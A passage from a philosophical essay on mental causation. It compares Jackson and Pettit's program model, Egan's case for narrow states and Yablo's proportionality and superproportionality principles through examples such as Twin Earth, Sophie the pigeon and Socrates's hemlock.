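Perhaps a rival is independent only if it is separate from the property, meaning that it neither helps to realize the property nor forms part of it. The man's sex is separate from his taking the pill, so the condition excludes the pill as causally relevant. The particles help to realize the peg's squareness, and Oscar's neural state helps to realize his desire for water, so squareness and the desire both remain relevant, as Jackson and Pettit want. But the desire for water forms part of the combined property of desiring water and living near a post office, so it is not an independent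 rival to that property, and the condition does not exclude the combined property.

Alternatively, a rival might be independent if it could have been present without the property. This condition excludes the post office, because Oscar could have desired water while living miles from one, and he would still have reached. But it also excludes the desire for water, because the twin has Oscar's internal state without desiring water, and in these circumstances that state necessitates reaching. It even excludes the peg's squareness. Any rigid peg whose face is more than an inch across at its widest will get stuck in a one-inch hole, and a peg can be that wide without being square. A condition that makes squareness irrelevant is clearly too strict for Jackson and Pettit.

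So the remedy for the pill does not separate the desire for water from the post office. The difference in their histories is not enough to separate them either. Oscar learned to reach for glasses partly because water had quenched his thirst before, so water, unlike the post office, helped to shape the internal state that now moves his arm. But this shows only that his encounters with water were earlier causes of that state. Similarly, a locksmith's work helps to explain why a key has its shape, but the key does not open the door in virtue of having been cut by that locksmith, since a key of the same shape would open it whoever had cut it.

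Another possibility is that the post office is an addition to a desire that is complete without it, whereas taking the water out of a desire for water may leave no desire at all. Yablo's defense depends on this kind of distinction, between wide states that contain a complete internal substitute and wide states that do not. The idea is promising, but we cannot draw the distinction from programming alone, because whether a property programs for an effect depends only on what the property guarantees.

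### Narrow content as a rival program

Defenders of wide content might hope that no narrow desire exists to compete with it. Jackson and Pettit themselves gave up this hope in *Some Content is Narrow* (1993), although the usual arguments for narrow content did not impress them. One is to find a sentence of the form "S believes that P" that is true of a person if and only if it is true of all the person's duplicates. They point out that this is hard because there are Twin Earth examples for so many sentences. Another is to argue that only narrow content can play the causal and explanatory role that a scientific psychology requires, as in Fodor's "methodological solipsism", the policy of studying mental processes without reference to the thinker's surroundings. Jackson and Pettit find such arguments open to serious objection, and add that they would show at most that content "had better be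 narrow", not that any content is narrow.

So they did not concede that wide content fails to explain behavior. But if some content is narrow, Oscar may also have a narrow desire for the familiar clear liquid, and this desire would program for his reaching too. The program model allows two properties to program for the same effect. For example, the peg's squareness and its being more than an inch across both program for its getting stuck. If the wide and the narrow desire both pass the test, the test gives us no reason to say that Oscar reached because he wanted water in particular.

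Loar devised another example that seems to favor the narrow desire. Someone gives us a diary and tells us that its author lives either on Earth or on Twin Earth, but not which. According to Loar, we could explain the author's behavior perfectly well without knowing whether "water" in the diary refers to H2O or to XYZ. He concludes that the author would share the relevant psychological content with a twin on the other planet.

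A fact may be relevant even if we can explain what happened without knowing it. A detective who knows only that the victim swallowed either arsenic or cyanide can explain why he died. If it was arsenic, the arsenic killed him, even though the detective does not know this. The comparison is imperfect because arsenic and cyanide act on the body in different ways, while a desire for water and a desire for twater move the arm through the same internal state. The detective would learn more about how the victim died by finding out which poison it was, but we would learn nothing more about how the diarist's arm moved by finding out which planet the diarist lived on.

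Some philosophers reject wide mental content altogether. Kuczynski (2007) discusses the program model in *Jackson and Pettit on program-causality and content-externalism*, a chapter in a book that defends content-internalism together with semantic externalism. On this combination, people's surroundings help determine what their words mean but not what they think. Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O, as Putnam said, but his thoughts have the same content as his twin's. Oscar's desire then has no wide content that could be causally idle, so the threat from within disappears.

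This position faces a difficulty because people use words to say what they want. If Oscar's words "I want water" are about H2O and sincerely express his desire, it is natural to think that the desire is about H2O too. A content-internalist has to explain why it isn't. Jackson and Pettit can reply that whether thoughts have wide content and whether the program model is correct are separate questions. Even if all mental content were narrow, neural states would still realize it, and one could still ask how content can be causally relevant to behavior that the neurons produce.

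### Egan's case for narrow states

Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, accepts that mental states have wide content but denies that psychologists should classify them by it. Many philosophers argue that psychologists must, because the facts psychologists want to explain involve people's surroundings. For example, a theory of vision should explain how people see the distance to objects, and that distance is a fact about their surroundings. Egan replies that narrow states, together with separate facts about the surroundings, can explain such facts.

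Egan's main example is David Marr's theory of vision. One part of the visual system, which she calls the visex, calculates depth from the small differences between the images in the two eyes. Egan thinks this part essentially computes a mathematical function. If light traveled along bent paths, the visex would still compute the same function, but its outputs would no longer correspond to distances. Adapting a thought experiment by Martin Davies, she imagines another creature with a physically identical part, the audex, in its auditory system, where it represents properties of sounds. If someone swapped the two parts, neither creature would behave any differently, so she counts them as the same mechanism. She thinks there is probably a real case too, because the filter that first processes the image in Marr's theory computes a function that smooths curves, and the other senses are likely to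 have a device that does the same.

Wide content remains useful on this account. A purely mathematical description of the visex leaves out depth, so it cannot explain how anyone sees depth. We have to add that the visex's outputs vary with how far away things are in normal surroundings. Egan also does not think that psychologists need narrow content. Marr described inner structures as representing things in the outside world wherever he could, and as representing features of the image only when they matched nothing outside that was easy to describe.

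Christopher Peacocke objects that if computations involve only non-semantic properties, they can explain only non-semantic properties, so they cannot explain why someone is in a state with a particular content. Egan answers that facts about content do not need to be explained by states that have their contents essentially, because otherwise we could never explain content in terms of anything more basic. Other critics, including Shapiro and Butler, think it absurd that on her view the states in a theory of vision are not essentially visual. She accepts this, since a state can be visual because of its location and connections.

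Her account implies that Oscar's internal computations explain why his arm moved, and that his connection with H2O explains why the movement was an attempt to get water. On Jackson and Pettit's program model, by contrast, his wanting water is relevant to the movement itself.

Egan also argues that narrow classification is better because it yields more general theories. A theory that ignores the thinker's surroundings applies to Oscar and his twin alike. It also treats the surroundings as a separate variable, so psychologists can work out how someone would behave in different surroundings. This argument is awkward for Jackson and Pettit, who recommend program explanations because they cover more possible cases than process explanations do.

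Defenders of wide content can reply that an explanation in terms of narrow states does not exclude one in terms of wide content, and Egan herself says only that narrow classification is preferable other things being equal. *Content and Psychological Explanation* also defends wide classification on the ground that states with different contents tend to have different causes and effects in the environment. This gives psychologists a reason to distinguish Oscar's desire from his twin's when explaining what people obtain, but not when explaining the movement of the arm.

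A stronger reply is that computational descriptions are general in one way and specific in another. They group Oscar with his twin but separate two thirsty people whose brains use different algorithms, while "he wants water" does the reverse. Grouping the thirsty people together is far more useful for predicting what people on Earth will do, since no one here has a twin on another planet and no two brains are exactly alike. But "he wants the stuff he takes to be water" covers both the thirsty people and the twins. So "he wants water" covers many different brains because it describes people by what they want rather than by how their brains work, and whether the liquid is H2O or XYZ makes no difference to that.

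## How proportionality works

Jackson and Pettit's test allows properties that contain more than an effect needs, such as the ladder's being a good conductor *and* green. Yablo's proportionality requirement excludes them. Much like the program model, it requires a cause to contain enough for its effect, but it also requires the cause to contain nothing unnecessary for the effect. To state the requirement exactly, we have to say what it is for one candidate cause to contain another, and how to tell whether an effect needed what a candidate contains.

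### Drinking and guzzling

A determinable is a general property, and its determinates are specific ways of having it. Scarlet and crimson are determinates of red, and red is itself a determinate of being colored. W. E. Johnson introduced the terms in 1921. Harbecke (2013), in *Mental Causation and the New Compatibilism*, describes how Yablo extended the relation from properties to events in the early 1990s. One event determines another if for the first to occur is for the second to occur in a certain way.

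Suppose that Socrates guzzled the hemlock. Guzzling is a way of drinking, so he also drank it. Yablo counts the drinking and the guzzling as two events, although they happened in the same place at the same time, because the drinking would have occurred without the guzzling if Socrates had sipped the hemlock.

In Yablo's terms, the drinking is an *intensive part* of the guzzling. An intensive part can fill the same stretch of space and time as its whole, but less has to be true for it to occur. The more familiar extensive parts take up less space or time than their wholes, as a hand does compared with a body, or the Battle of the Bulge compared with the Second World War. A is an intensive part of B if confining A to certain possible worlds, or ways things might have been, gives us B. Socrates guzzles the hemlock in only some of the worlds in which he drinks it.

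The more general event is the part because the conditions that must hold for it to occur are all included in the conditions for the more specific event. The guzzling requires everything the drinking requires, and also that he drank fast. A conjunction contains its conjuncts in the same way, so a patch's being red is an intensive part of its being red and round.

### Screening off and the pigeon

To test whether a detail was necessary for an effect, we ask whether the effect would still have occurred without it. Suppose Suzy screams while throwing a rock that breaks a window. If she had thrown the rock without screaming, the window would still have broken, so the throw screens off the scream from the breaking. In general, x screens off y from an effect e if e would still have occurred had x occurred without y. In symbols, (x & ¬y) □→ e, where "A □→ B" means "if A had been the case, B would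 have been the case".

Yablo then states the proportionality principle. An event c causes an effect e only if:

1. no part of c screens off c from e, and
2. c screens off from e everything that c is part of.

The first clause excludes c if it includes more than the effect required, that is, if part of c would have brought about the effect on its own. The second clause excludes c if it was not enough for the effect, that is, if the effect would not have occurred unless some further detail had accompanied c.

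Yablo's best-known example is Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks it. Touborg (2022), in *Relativizing proportionality to a domain of events*, works through three candidate causes of the peck.

- *The chip's being scarlet.* Its being red is part of this. If the chip had been red without being scarlet, say crimson, Sophie would still have pecked. So the redness screens off the scarletness, which fails the first clause.
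- *The chip's being colored.* This is part of its being red. If the chip had been colored without being red, say blue, Sophie would not have pecked. So its being colored does not screen off its being red, and it fails the second clause.
- *The chip's being red.* Sophie would not have pecked at something colored but not red, and she would have pecked at something red but not scarlet. So it passes both.

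On the program model, by contrast, the chip's being scarlet programs for the peck just as well as its being red does. Everything scarlet is red, so Sophie would have pecked however the chip came to be scarlet. Only its being colored fails Jackson and Pettit's invariance test. Proportionality also rules out its being scarlet, for the same reason that it rules out the ladder's green paint and Oscar's post office.

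Jackson and Pettit's own peg example shows a drawback of this strictness. A peg with a one-inch square face is more than an inch across at its widest, and that width alone would have been enough to get it stuck. So the peg's squareness is not proportional to its getting stuck, even though "it's square" seems a perfectly good answer to what went wrong.

### Pain, brain state and wince

The threat from below is the argument that a brain state had already guaranteed a person's wince, so her pain, being distinct from the brain state, did nothing to cause it. Yablo traces the threat to a picture on which mental states depend on more basic neural states. He thinks that anyone who accepts this picture must accept Thomas Huxley's 1874 conclusion that what we call volition is only a symbol of the brain state that causes the act. Identifying the pain with the brain state would reject the picture, but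 it would evade the original question of how mental states could affect physical ones while being different from them. Yablo instead proposes that the pain is an intensive part of the brain state, because he considers the relation of part to whole the most intimate one after identity.

If he is right, the exclusion principle does not apply here. Suppose a pigeon is trained to peck at patches that are both red and round. A patch's being red and round is sufficient for the peck, but nobody would infer that its redness is irrelevant, because its redness is part of its being red and round. The principle still excludes candidate causes that are not part of the sufficient cause. Douglas Spaulding's command to the courthouse clock is not part of the turning of its cogwheel, so he still did not make the clock boom.

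Proportionality gives us a reason to prefer the pain to the brain state as the cause of the wince. Without such a reason, a skeptic could grant everything so far and still say that the brain state is the real cause, because we do not want two causes. If she had been in the same pain with slightly different neurons firing, she would still have winced. So the pain screens off the brain state, as the chip's redness screens off its being scarlet. The pain is also not too specific, at least compared with her being in some mental state or other, because most mental states do not make people wince.

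The principle never allows both an event and one of its parts to be causes of the same effect. If the pain causes the wince, it must screen off the brain state, so the brain state fails the first clause. Taken literally, then, the principle implies that the brain state did not cause the wince, which contradicts textbook accounts of pain. The brain state may still have been sufficient for the wince, so a comparison of proportionality will not persuade a skeptic who thinks that a sufficient physical condition is enough to exclude the pain. To answer that skeptic, Yablo needs the claim that parts and wholes do not compete as causes.

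The argument also depends on the factual assumption that the wince would still have occurred if the pain had been implemented by different neural activity. Yablo says the pain is the better candidate only "to the extent that" this is so. The assumption is plausible for an ordinary wince, since people in pain wince even though no two brains are wired alike. But some change in the neurons would stop the wince while leaving the pain as it is, and the argument works only if no such change would have occurred had the pain been present without that exact brain state.

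The argument does not automatically extend to wide content either. Oscar's twin shares his brain state but does not desire water, so the desire is not part of that state. At most, it could be part of a larger physical condition that also includes Oscar's past dealings with H2O.

### Truth, explanation or good phrasing

Most people would agree that "the chip's being red caused Sophie to peck" is somehow better than "the chip's being scarlet caused Sophie to peck", but they disagree about what is wrong with the second claim. Rubenstein's survey of the debate, *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, sorts the answers into metaphysical, epistemic and pragmatic.

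On the metaphysical reading, proportionality bears on whether a causal claim is true. In its strong form, this reading makes the claim about scarlet false. Rubenstein finds that philosophers often discuss this view but seldom hold it, and names Christian List and Peter Menzies, and Michael Strevens, as prominent exceptions. He adds that people wrongly attribute it to Yablo, who wrote in "Mental Causation" (1992) that we should normally prefer the more proportional of two candidates, and in 2003 that we should trade proportionality off against naturalness. (A natural property marks a real division in the world, as being an electron does and being an electron or a teacup does not.) The misattribution is easy to understand, because Yablo begins *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* by saying that we want causes to be proportional "as far as possible", but then states the strong form,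 a principle of the form "c causes e only if".

On the epistemic reading, the chip's being scarlet caused the peck, but its being red explains the peck better. James Woodward and Brad Weslake defend versions of this reading. Woodward counts something as a cause if some way of changing it would have changed the effect, and replacing the scarlet chip with a blue one would have stopped Sophie from pecking. Rubenstein also attributes this reading to Jackson and Pettit, because they hold that Fred's cough caused the conductor's annoyance while the fact that *someone* coughed explains it. Their example fits the reading, but their general account does not quite fit, since their definition of programming does not favor the more general of two properties that both guarantee the effect.

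On the pragmatic reading, proportionality concerns what is apt to say. Bontly (2005), in *Proportionality, causation, and exclusion*, suggests that our preference for proportional causes may come from Paul Grice's conversational rule that speakers should give as much information as the occasion requires and no more. Saying that a bolt's sudden snapping caused a bridge to collapse suggests that the suddenness mattered. If it did not, the statement is misleading but may still be true. Cei Maslen objects that the more specific claim is not clearly the more informative one. If we learn that the bolt's snapping caused the collapse, we may learn that a gradual snapping would have done so too, which the claim about a sudden snapping does not tell us.

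These readings have different implications for mental causation. If proportionality is only about phrasing, it gives us no reason to favor the pain over the brain state as the cause of the wince. If it is about explanation, psychologists are right to cite the pain, even though the brain state also caused the wince. Only the metaphysical reading could support the conclusion that the pain caused the wince and the brain state did not.

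### Whether pains are parts of brain states

Many critics have objected that mental properties do not stand to neural ones as red stands to scarlet. Worley gives a stricter account of determination in *Determination and mental causation* (1997) and argues that Yablo's solution does not work on two common views of the mental. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) lists three necessary conditions for determination that the relation between the mental and the physical fails to meet. One is that determinates of the same determinable exclude each other. For example, nothing can be both scarlet and crimson all over at once. But it seems possible for one person to be in two neural states at once, each sufficient for the same mental state.

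Harbecke accepts that this is a real difference but denies that it damages Yablo's theory. Johnson's relation held between concepts, so anyone who understands "scarlet" can work out that scarlet things are red. Yablo needs the relation to hold only in the world. For example, a body at 95°C has some exact microphysical property that guarantees this temperature, but nobody could find that out by thinking about the concepts. On Harbecke's reading, Yablo uses colors and shades to show that two things can be different without being rivals, while his theory rests on a claim about the essences of events. An event's essence consists of the properties without which it could not have occurred, and the claim is that the essence of the brain state includes everything in the essence of the pain, and more.

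This reply seems right as far as it goes. Applying the proportionality principle to the pain and the brain state requires only that the brain state could not have occurred without the pain, and that the pain could have occurred without that brain state. It does not require that different brain states exclude each other. Yablo's own example of a red and round patch also doesn't fit the traditional sense of determination, because being red and round is not a specific shade of red.

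Harbecke, however, has his own objection, which is that Yablo faces a problem whether the properties that make up the pain's essence are mental, physical or neither. If they are mental, the brain state has mental properties in its essence, and it is unclear why we should call it physical. Its remaining properties may also be enough to cause the wince, in which case the mental ones look redundant again. If they are physical, the pain is just a less detailed physical event, and Yablo has explained mental causation away. If they are neither, calling one event mental and the other physical is only a manner of speaking.

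A physicalist can accept the second option. Suppose the essence of a pain is that some state of the body plays a certain role, such as registering damage and making the person try to avoid it. Then a pain is something physical, described in less detail than a neuroscientist would use. This doesn't explain pain away, just as discovering what all red surfaces have in common wouldn't explain redness away. It is also compatible with Yablo's conclusion that the less detailed event is a cause.

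Yablo's answer to the threat from below also assumes that the pain is an intensive part of the brain state, which is harder to defend against someone who does not already believe it. It is true only if, in *every* possible world, a creature with the brain state also has the pain. Some dualists think that a creature could have had exactly the same brain state and felt nothing, even if the laws of nature rule this out in our world. For them the pain is no more part of the brain state than Douglas's command is part of the clockwork. Yablo's answer therefore helps physicalists who deny that pains are identical with brain states, but not these dualists.

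### The trouble with hemlock

On the strong reading, proportionality implies that Socrates's drinking hemlock did not cause his death, although we ordinarily think it did. He would still have died if he had drunk some other lethal poison, so his drinking a lethal poison, which is part of his drinking hemlock, screens off the hemlock. Bontly points out that the principle would make us give up many causal claims of this kind. The poison may be screened off too, since Socrates would also have died if he had done something else fatal. Laura Franklin-Hall raises the same problem for the case of Sophie the pigeon. Sophie would perhaps have pecked if someone had given her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum, so the best cause of her pecking seems to be that one of these things happened or that someone showed her a red target. That claim is true, but it hardly explains why she pecked.

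Other causes contain too little. Billy promises to water Suzy's flowers while she is away, but he doesn't, and they die. They would have lived if a neighbor had watered them, so Billy's failure was not enough, and the cause was that nobody watered them. In *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, Rubenstein describes another case, which Bram Vaassen raised. In some physically possible ways of showing Sophie a red target, a stray particle flies off it and kills her before she can peck. Strictly, then, even the target's being red does not screen off the more specific condition of its being red and emitting no such particle. Proportionality therefore faces the same difficulty that the vaporizing film raised for program explanation.

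Shapiro and Sober attack the requirement itself in *Against proportionality* (2012), arguing that once we recognize that causal claims are contrastive, neither their meaning nor the pragmatics of making them justifies proportionality. A contrastive claim contains a "rather than", stated or implied. For example, the chip's being scarlet rather than blue caused Sophie to peck rather than not peck, but its being scarlet rather than crimson did not. Speakers who leave the contrast implicit can say something true by citing scarlet, and no separate rule against excess detail is needed to explain why the claim sometimes sounds wrong. Menzies (2006), in *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*, thinks Yablo's observations about determinables point in this direction too, but denies that they have the force Yablo gave them.

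Yablo later responded by trading off proportionality against naturalness. This handles the tickling and cerebellum cases well, because a list of unrelated stimuli is not a natural kind of event. It handles the Socrates case less well because, as Rubenstein observes, it is unclear that drinking some poison is any less natural than drinking hemlock.

Touborg keeps proportionality as a strict condition on causation but makes it relative to a domain of events. The principle requires a cause to do better than its parts and the wholes it belongs to, but Touborg counts only those in the domain. If the domain contains the drinking of hemlock but nothing more general, such as the drinking of a lethal poison, drinking hemlock meets this condition. What we say usually determines the domain. If Tom says "My sister is picking me up at the station", listeners who did not know that he had a sister accept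 that he does, which David Lewis called accommodation. Touborg thinks that someone who hears that hemlock caused Socrates's death similarly adopts a domain in which the claim is true.

Touborg's proposal explains why our judgment about a cause can change when someone suggests another, which is awkward for the other views. Suppose a platform can hold 1,000 kilograms, someone puts 1,600 kilograms on it, and it collapses. We accept that the weight's being 1,600 kilograms caused the collapse until someone suggests that the cause was its being over 1,000, and then we prefer the second claim. On Touborg's account, the second speaker has enlarged the domain, and the first claim is no longer true relative to it. We should choose the domain according to what we want to know. An engineer who wants to prevent another collapse needs the larger one, while a historian may care more about what was actually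 in Socrates's cup.

The drawback is that nearly any cause can meet the proportionality requirement if the domain is small enough. Relative to a domain of neural events alone, the brain state caused the wince. Touborg can reply that when someone asks whether the pain *or* the brain state caused the wince, both are in the domain, and the pain is the cause. She can also say that the two are never both causes relative to the same domain, so we never have to count the wince as having two causes. But a neurosurgeon may have good reason to leave pains out of her domain, and she will then be right to say that the brain state caused the wince. The pain is still a cause relative to some domains, but it is not a better candidate than the brain state in general, which is less than Yablo wanted.

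McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, looks at the alternatives we have in mind when we ask what caused something, instead of restricting the candidate causes. McDonald's version of proportionality, which comes from Woodward, compares sets of alternatives, such as the chip's being red or not red. The alternatives in a set must cover every possibility open in the situation, and no two of them can hold together. Suppose a factory makes only scarlet and cyan chips. Then "scarlet or cyan" covers every possibility, and the chip's being scarlet is proportional to the peck. Its being scarlet would not be proportional if the chip could have been any color.

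On this view, the objection about hemlock brings in possibilities that the original claim left out. If we are told only that Socrates drank hemlock and died, the natural alternative is that he didn't drink it, in which case he would have lived. McDonald considers the suggestion that he might have eaten hemlock leaves instead. If he could have done both, eating and drinking are separate matters, and we should hold fixed that he ate none when we ask what difference drinking it made. If his jailer could afford either the leaves or a hemlock drink but not both, the cause of his death was his consuming hemlock, and McDonald thinks we would naturally say so.

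That last verdict is doubtful. If the jailer bought the drink and Socrates drank it, most people would still say that drinking it killed him, even after hearing about the leaves. Similarly, suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window and Suzy's hits first. Someone's throwing a rock screens off Suzy's throw, since the window would have broken anyway, but her throw still broke it. Yablo recognized that his conditions give the wrong results in cases with a backup cause. McDonald's reply accounts for many ordinary claims where no backup is being considered, but people's judgments about what actually happened do not seem to depend on the alternatives as closely as the strong reading requires. It is safer to treat proportionality as a reason for preferring one candidate cause to another, as Yablo did in 1992, than as a condition that every cause must meet.

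Even as a way of choosing between candidate causes, proportionality covers only those related as part to whole. A coin makes a certain sound when it hits the floor because of its size and shape. Its value seems irrelevant to the sound, but Rubenstein reports Verónica Gómez Sánchez's argument that proportionality does not exclude it. A coin of that size and shape could have had another value, so the value is not part of the size and shape. Nor are the size and shape part of the value. Since mints make coins of different values in different sizes, a coin of another value would have made a slightly different sound. A coin's value depends on laws and customs outside it, much as the content of Oscar's desire depends on what is in the lakes.

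## Yablo's defense of wide content against internal causes

Yablo's defense of wide content relies on proportionality comparing only candidates related as part to whole. He first set it out in "Wide Causation" (1997) and restated it in "Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations" (2001).

### Surplus detail inside and outside

Proportionality seems to count against Oscar's desire for *water* as much as against the exact neurons that cause a wince, since he would have reached for twater too. In the abstract of the 2001 paper, Yablo asks why extra detail about the surroundings should violate proportionality any less than extra microstructural detail.

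Yablo's answer depends on the exact wording of the principle, which excludes a candidate cause if one of the candidate's own parts screens it off, but not if something else does. The principle excludes the chip's being scarlet in favor of its being red because nothing can be scarlet without being red. So even if Oscar's internal state screens off his desire for water, the principle excludes the desire only if the internal state is part of it, which requires that nobody could want water without being in that state.

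Yablo therefore distinguishes thick wide states from thin ones. A thick state has enough internal detail that removing everything about the surroundings leaves a complete internal substitute, such as a narrow desire. Doing the same to a thin state leaves too little to form a substitute.

For example, suppose that nobody could want water without thinking of it as the clear, tasteless liquid that quenches thirst. Everyone who wanted water would then have a narrow desire for a liquid of that kind, and the desire for water would be thick. But a small child who has only ever drunk milk might hear adults praise something called "water" and want to try some, with no idea what it looks or tastes like. If she and Oscar both want water, then wanting water does not require thinking of it as Oscar does, and the desire they share is thinner than it first seemed.

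Yablo concedes that the threat from within may succeed against thick states, because their internal parts screen them off. He claims only that proportionality gives us no reason to exclude thin states. The 2001 paper's defense of everyday explanations depends on how many ordinary beliefs and desires are thin, but the paper does not argue that they are.

### Whether any desire is thin

Timothy Williamson has an argument that may help Yablo here. *Williamson’s proof of the primeness of mental states* (2004) presents it as an argument that beliefs have no narrow content at all. It relies on what Williamson calls free recombination. If a wide state were just an internal condition plus an external one, combining the internal condition from one case of the state with the external condition from another would always produce a case of the same state.

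Wanting H2O is not a fixed internal condition plus a fixed external one, so we cannot find its internal component simply by subtracting the surroundings. Suppose a sailor has two casks. In one case, the red cask holds H2O and the blue one XYZ, and he wants more of what he drank from the red cask. In another, the contents are swapped, and he wants more of what he drank from the blue cask. He wants H2O both times. But if we combine his insides from the first case with his surroundings from the second, he wants more of what was in the red cask, which is XYZ, so he does not want H2O.

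This does not yet show that the desire is thin. A stone cannot want water, so everyone who wants water must meet some internal condition, even if only that of being in one of the countless internal states that could amount to wanting water in some surroundings. On Yablo's definition, any condition that a state cannot occur without is part of that state, so the desire has at least one intrinsic part. Yablo therefore needs the qualification when he writes that thin states have no intrinsic parts "to speak of".

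Yablo can appeal to naturalness to explain why this leftover condition does not matter. According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, he suggested in 1997 and 2003 that a wide state and an internal state may each be a "local maximum" in the trade-off between proportionality and naturalness. Each contains detail that the effect did not need, but removing that detail would leave something less natural. Taking the water out of Oscar's desire leaves a long list of internal states with no obvious unity. Broadening his internal state to cover the other ways people want water produces the same kind of list.

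Yablo can say only that Oscar's desire and internal state do not exclude each other. This is a more modest result than his preference for the pain over the brain state as a cause.

### Superproportionality

To exclude a thin desire, an opponent needs a principle on which any rival can disqualify a cause, and not only the cause's own parts. Yablo calls this superproportionality. An event c causes an effect e only if:

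1. no other candidate cause screens off c from e, and
2. c screens off every other candidate cause from e.

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Yablo's collected papers notes that a principle of this kind would allow an event at most one cause and, given some reasonable further assumptions, would leave many events with no cause.

Oscar's reaching could easily be one of these. His internal state screens off his desire for water, since he would have reached even if he had wanted twater. But his desire also screens off that exact internal state, assuming he would still have reached if he had thought of water slightly differently. Each screens off the other, so both fail the first condition. An opponent who uses superproportionality to exclude the desire therefore has to exclude the internal state too.

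Yablo has two general arguments against the principle. He adapts one from Bertrand Russell's essay "On the Notion of Cause". If there is a gap in time between a cause and its effect, something must happen in between to connect them. Suppose a match lights a fuse and the fuse sets off a firework. Lighting the match was not really enough, because without the burning fuse the firework would not have exploded. It was not really required either, because once the fuse was burning, it made no difference whether a match had lit it. Superproportionality therefore implies that the match did not cause the explosion.

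The same reasoning applies to the burning fuse. Its last centimeter screens off the rest, and the last millimeter screens off the last centimeter. Russell pointed out that however short we make the cause, it will still have an earlier part that we could change without changing the effect. He meant this to discredit the notion of a cause. Yablo thinks it discredits superproportionality instead, since under that principle nothing could cause anything later than itself.

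The argument also applies to internal causes. Oscar's brain state occurs a fraction of a second before his muscles contract, and nerve impulses travel down his arm in between. If the same impulses had occurred without the brain state, his arm would still have moved, but no one concludes from this that his brain played no part in causing the movement.

An opponent could reply that the principle should cover only rivals that occur at the same time as the cause. This restriction avoids the absurd result about matches and fuses, so Yablo's other argument concerns simultaneous rivals.

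### How rivals eliminate one another

Suppose that n events occur together and each is a candidate for the cause of e. Under superproportionality, one candidate survives a rival only if it screens off the rival and the rival does not screen it off. Yablo assumes that each candidate is as likely as not to screen off any other, so the chance of surviving one rival is ½ × ½, or ¼. The chance of surviving all n − 1 rivals is (¼)<sup>n−1</sup>, and the chance of failing against at least one is 1 − (¼)<sup>n−1</sup>. Yablo multiplies the n chances of failure together to find the chance that every candidate fails, which he calls collective self-destruction:

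(1 − (¼)<sup>n−1</sup>)<sup>n</sup>

Multiplying them assumes that the candidates fail independently of one another. Yablo admits in a note that this is not strictly true, though he considers the formula close enough. If we learn that one candidate has failed, a rival may have eliminated it, so that rival's prospects look slightly better.

It is easy to correct. Two candidates can never both survive, because each would have to screen off the other, so their chances of survival add up. If the individual screening relations are independent, the chance that some candidate survives is n/4<sup>n−1</sup>, and the exact chance that every candidate fails is 1 − n/4<sup>n−1</sup>.

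| Number of candidates | Yablo's formula | Exact figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 50% |
| 3 | 82% | 81% |
| 4 | 94% | 94% |
| 5 | 98% | 98% |
| 6 | 99% | 99% |

The correction matters only when there are two candidates, and Yablo's conclusion stands.

The assumption that screening off is like a coin toss is more questionable. Yablo says that any other estimate would only make total elimination more likely. This is right if a single probability p applies to every pair, because p(1 − p) is never greater than ¼. But we expect a genuine cause to do better than its rivals. If one candidate has a 90 percent chance of screening off each rival, and each rival has only a 10 percent chance of screening it off, then the candidate has an 81 percent chance of surviving any given rival.

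Even so, its chance of surviving four such rivals is only about 43 percent. Yablo grants that the right candidate could survive them all, but it would have to fit the effect very closely. If there is even one possible situation in which the effect occurs without the cause, some rival may screen the cause off there. Only a cause that occurred in exactly the same possible situations as its effect would be entirely safe. No ordinary cause is like that, so Yablo compares this demand with the one in Russell's argument, that cause and effect occur at the same time.

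Ordinary proportionality eliminates far fewer candidates. If one candidate is part of another, as the chip's being red is part of its being scarlet, the principle always eliminates exactly one of them. If Sophie would have pecked at a chip that was red but not scarlet, it eliminates the chip's being scarlet, and if she would not have, it eliminates the chip's being red. Yablo notes that the candidates in a set cannot all be eliminated in this way unless there are at least four of them, and that even with larger sets this will be rare.

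### Principles between the two

Superproportionality is too strong, but it doesn't follow that only a candidate cause's own parts can disqualify it. Suppose a fire melts some wax and also gives off smoke. The smoke is clearly not the cause of the melting, and the heat screens it off, since the wax would have melted if there had been heat without smoke. But the heat is not part of the smoke, so proportionality does not exclude the smoke, just as it does not exclude a coin's value.

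The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* uses this example to argue that an effect can depend on something irrelevant to it. If there had been no smoke, there would have been no fire, and the wax would not have melted. It suggests that, for all we know, behavior depends on content in the same spurious way.

Yablo can reply that proportionality is only one condition on causes and that the smoke fails a more basic one. The encyclopedia's conditional relies on inferring from the missing smoke that there was no fire. If a fan had blown the smoke away and left the fire burning, the wax would still have melted, so the melting did not depend on the smoke in the sense that matters for causation.

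Oscar's reaching seems to depend on his desire in this sense. We could have removed his desire for water by giving him a drink a few minutes earlier, without replacing the liquid in every lake and tap he has ever used, and then he would not have reached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* makes a similar point about a woman named Lilian, who reaches out because she believes there is water in front of her. Her belief is wide, but in her environment it varies reliably with some internal state of her brain. So she would not have reached if she had not had the belief, although the internal state is what makes this true.

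This also answers an argument made elsewhere in the encyclopedia article that discusses the smoke, that externally fixed contents fail a test of dependence because the twin moves in the same way. The twin's situation is very remote. When we ask what would have happened if Oscar had not wanted water, we normally mean a situation in which he was not thirsty or wanted something else. Still, a skeptic can say that Oscar's reaching depends on his desire only because the desire comes with an internal state.

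Newman (2002), in *Causal efficacy and externalist mental content*, offers a principle that would support the skeptic without ruling out causes in general. The principle is that a property is not efficacious for an effect if something has it in virtue of another property that is already sufficient for that effect, other things being equal. Oscar wants water in virtue of his internal state and his history, which together are sufficient for his reaching, so his desire is not efficacious. Newman concludes that our commonsense belief in mental causation is compatible only with a strong form of internalism, the view that physical duplicates must be mental duplicates.

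But Newman's condition excludes more than wide content. Sophie's chip is red in virtue of being scarlet, and its being scarlet was sufficient for her peck, so its redness would not be efficacious either. The condition would even exclude a narrow desire, if Oscar has the desire in virtue of his neurons firing in a certain way and the desire is not identical to that firing. Anyone persuaded by Yablo's treatment of redness therefore has a reason to reject Newman's condition.

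The Internet Encyclopedia also objects to wide causation itself, and cites Yablo's 1997 paper as a defense of it. The objection is that a cause must touch its effect, or something must link the two across space. Suppose a woman waves because she sees a friend. She would still have waved if she had seen a perfect double of the friend instead. The fact that it was the friend seems too far away to have moved her arm.

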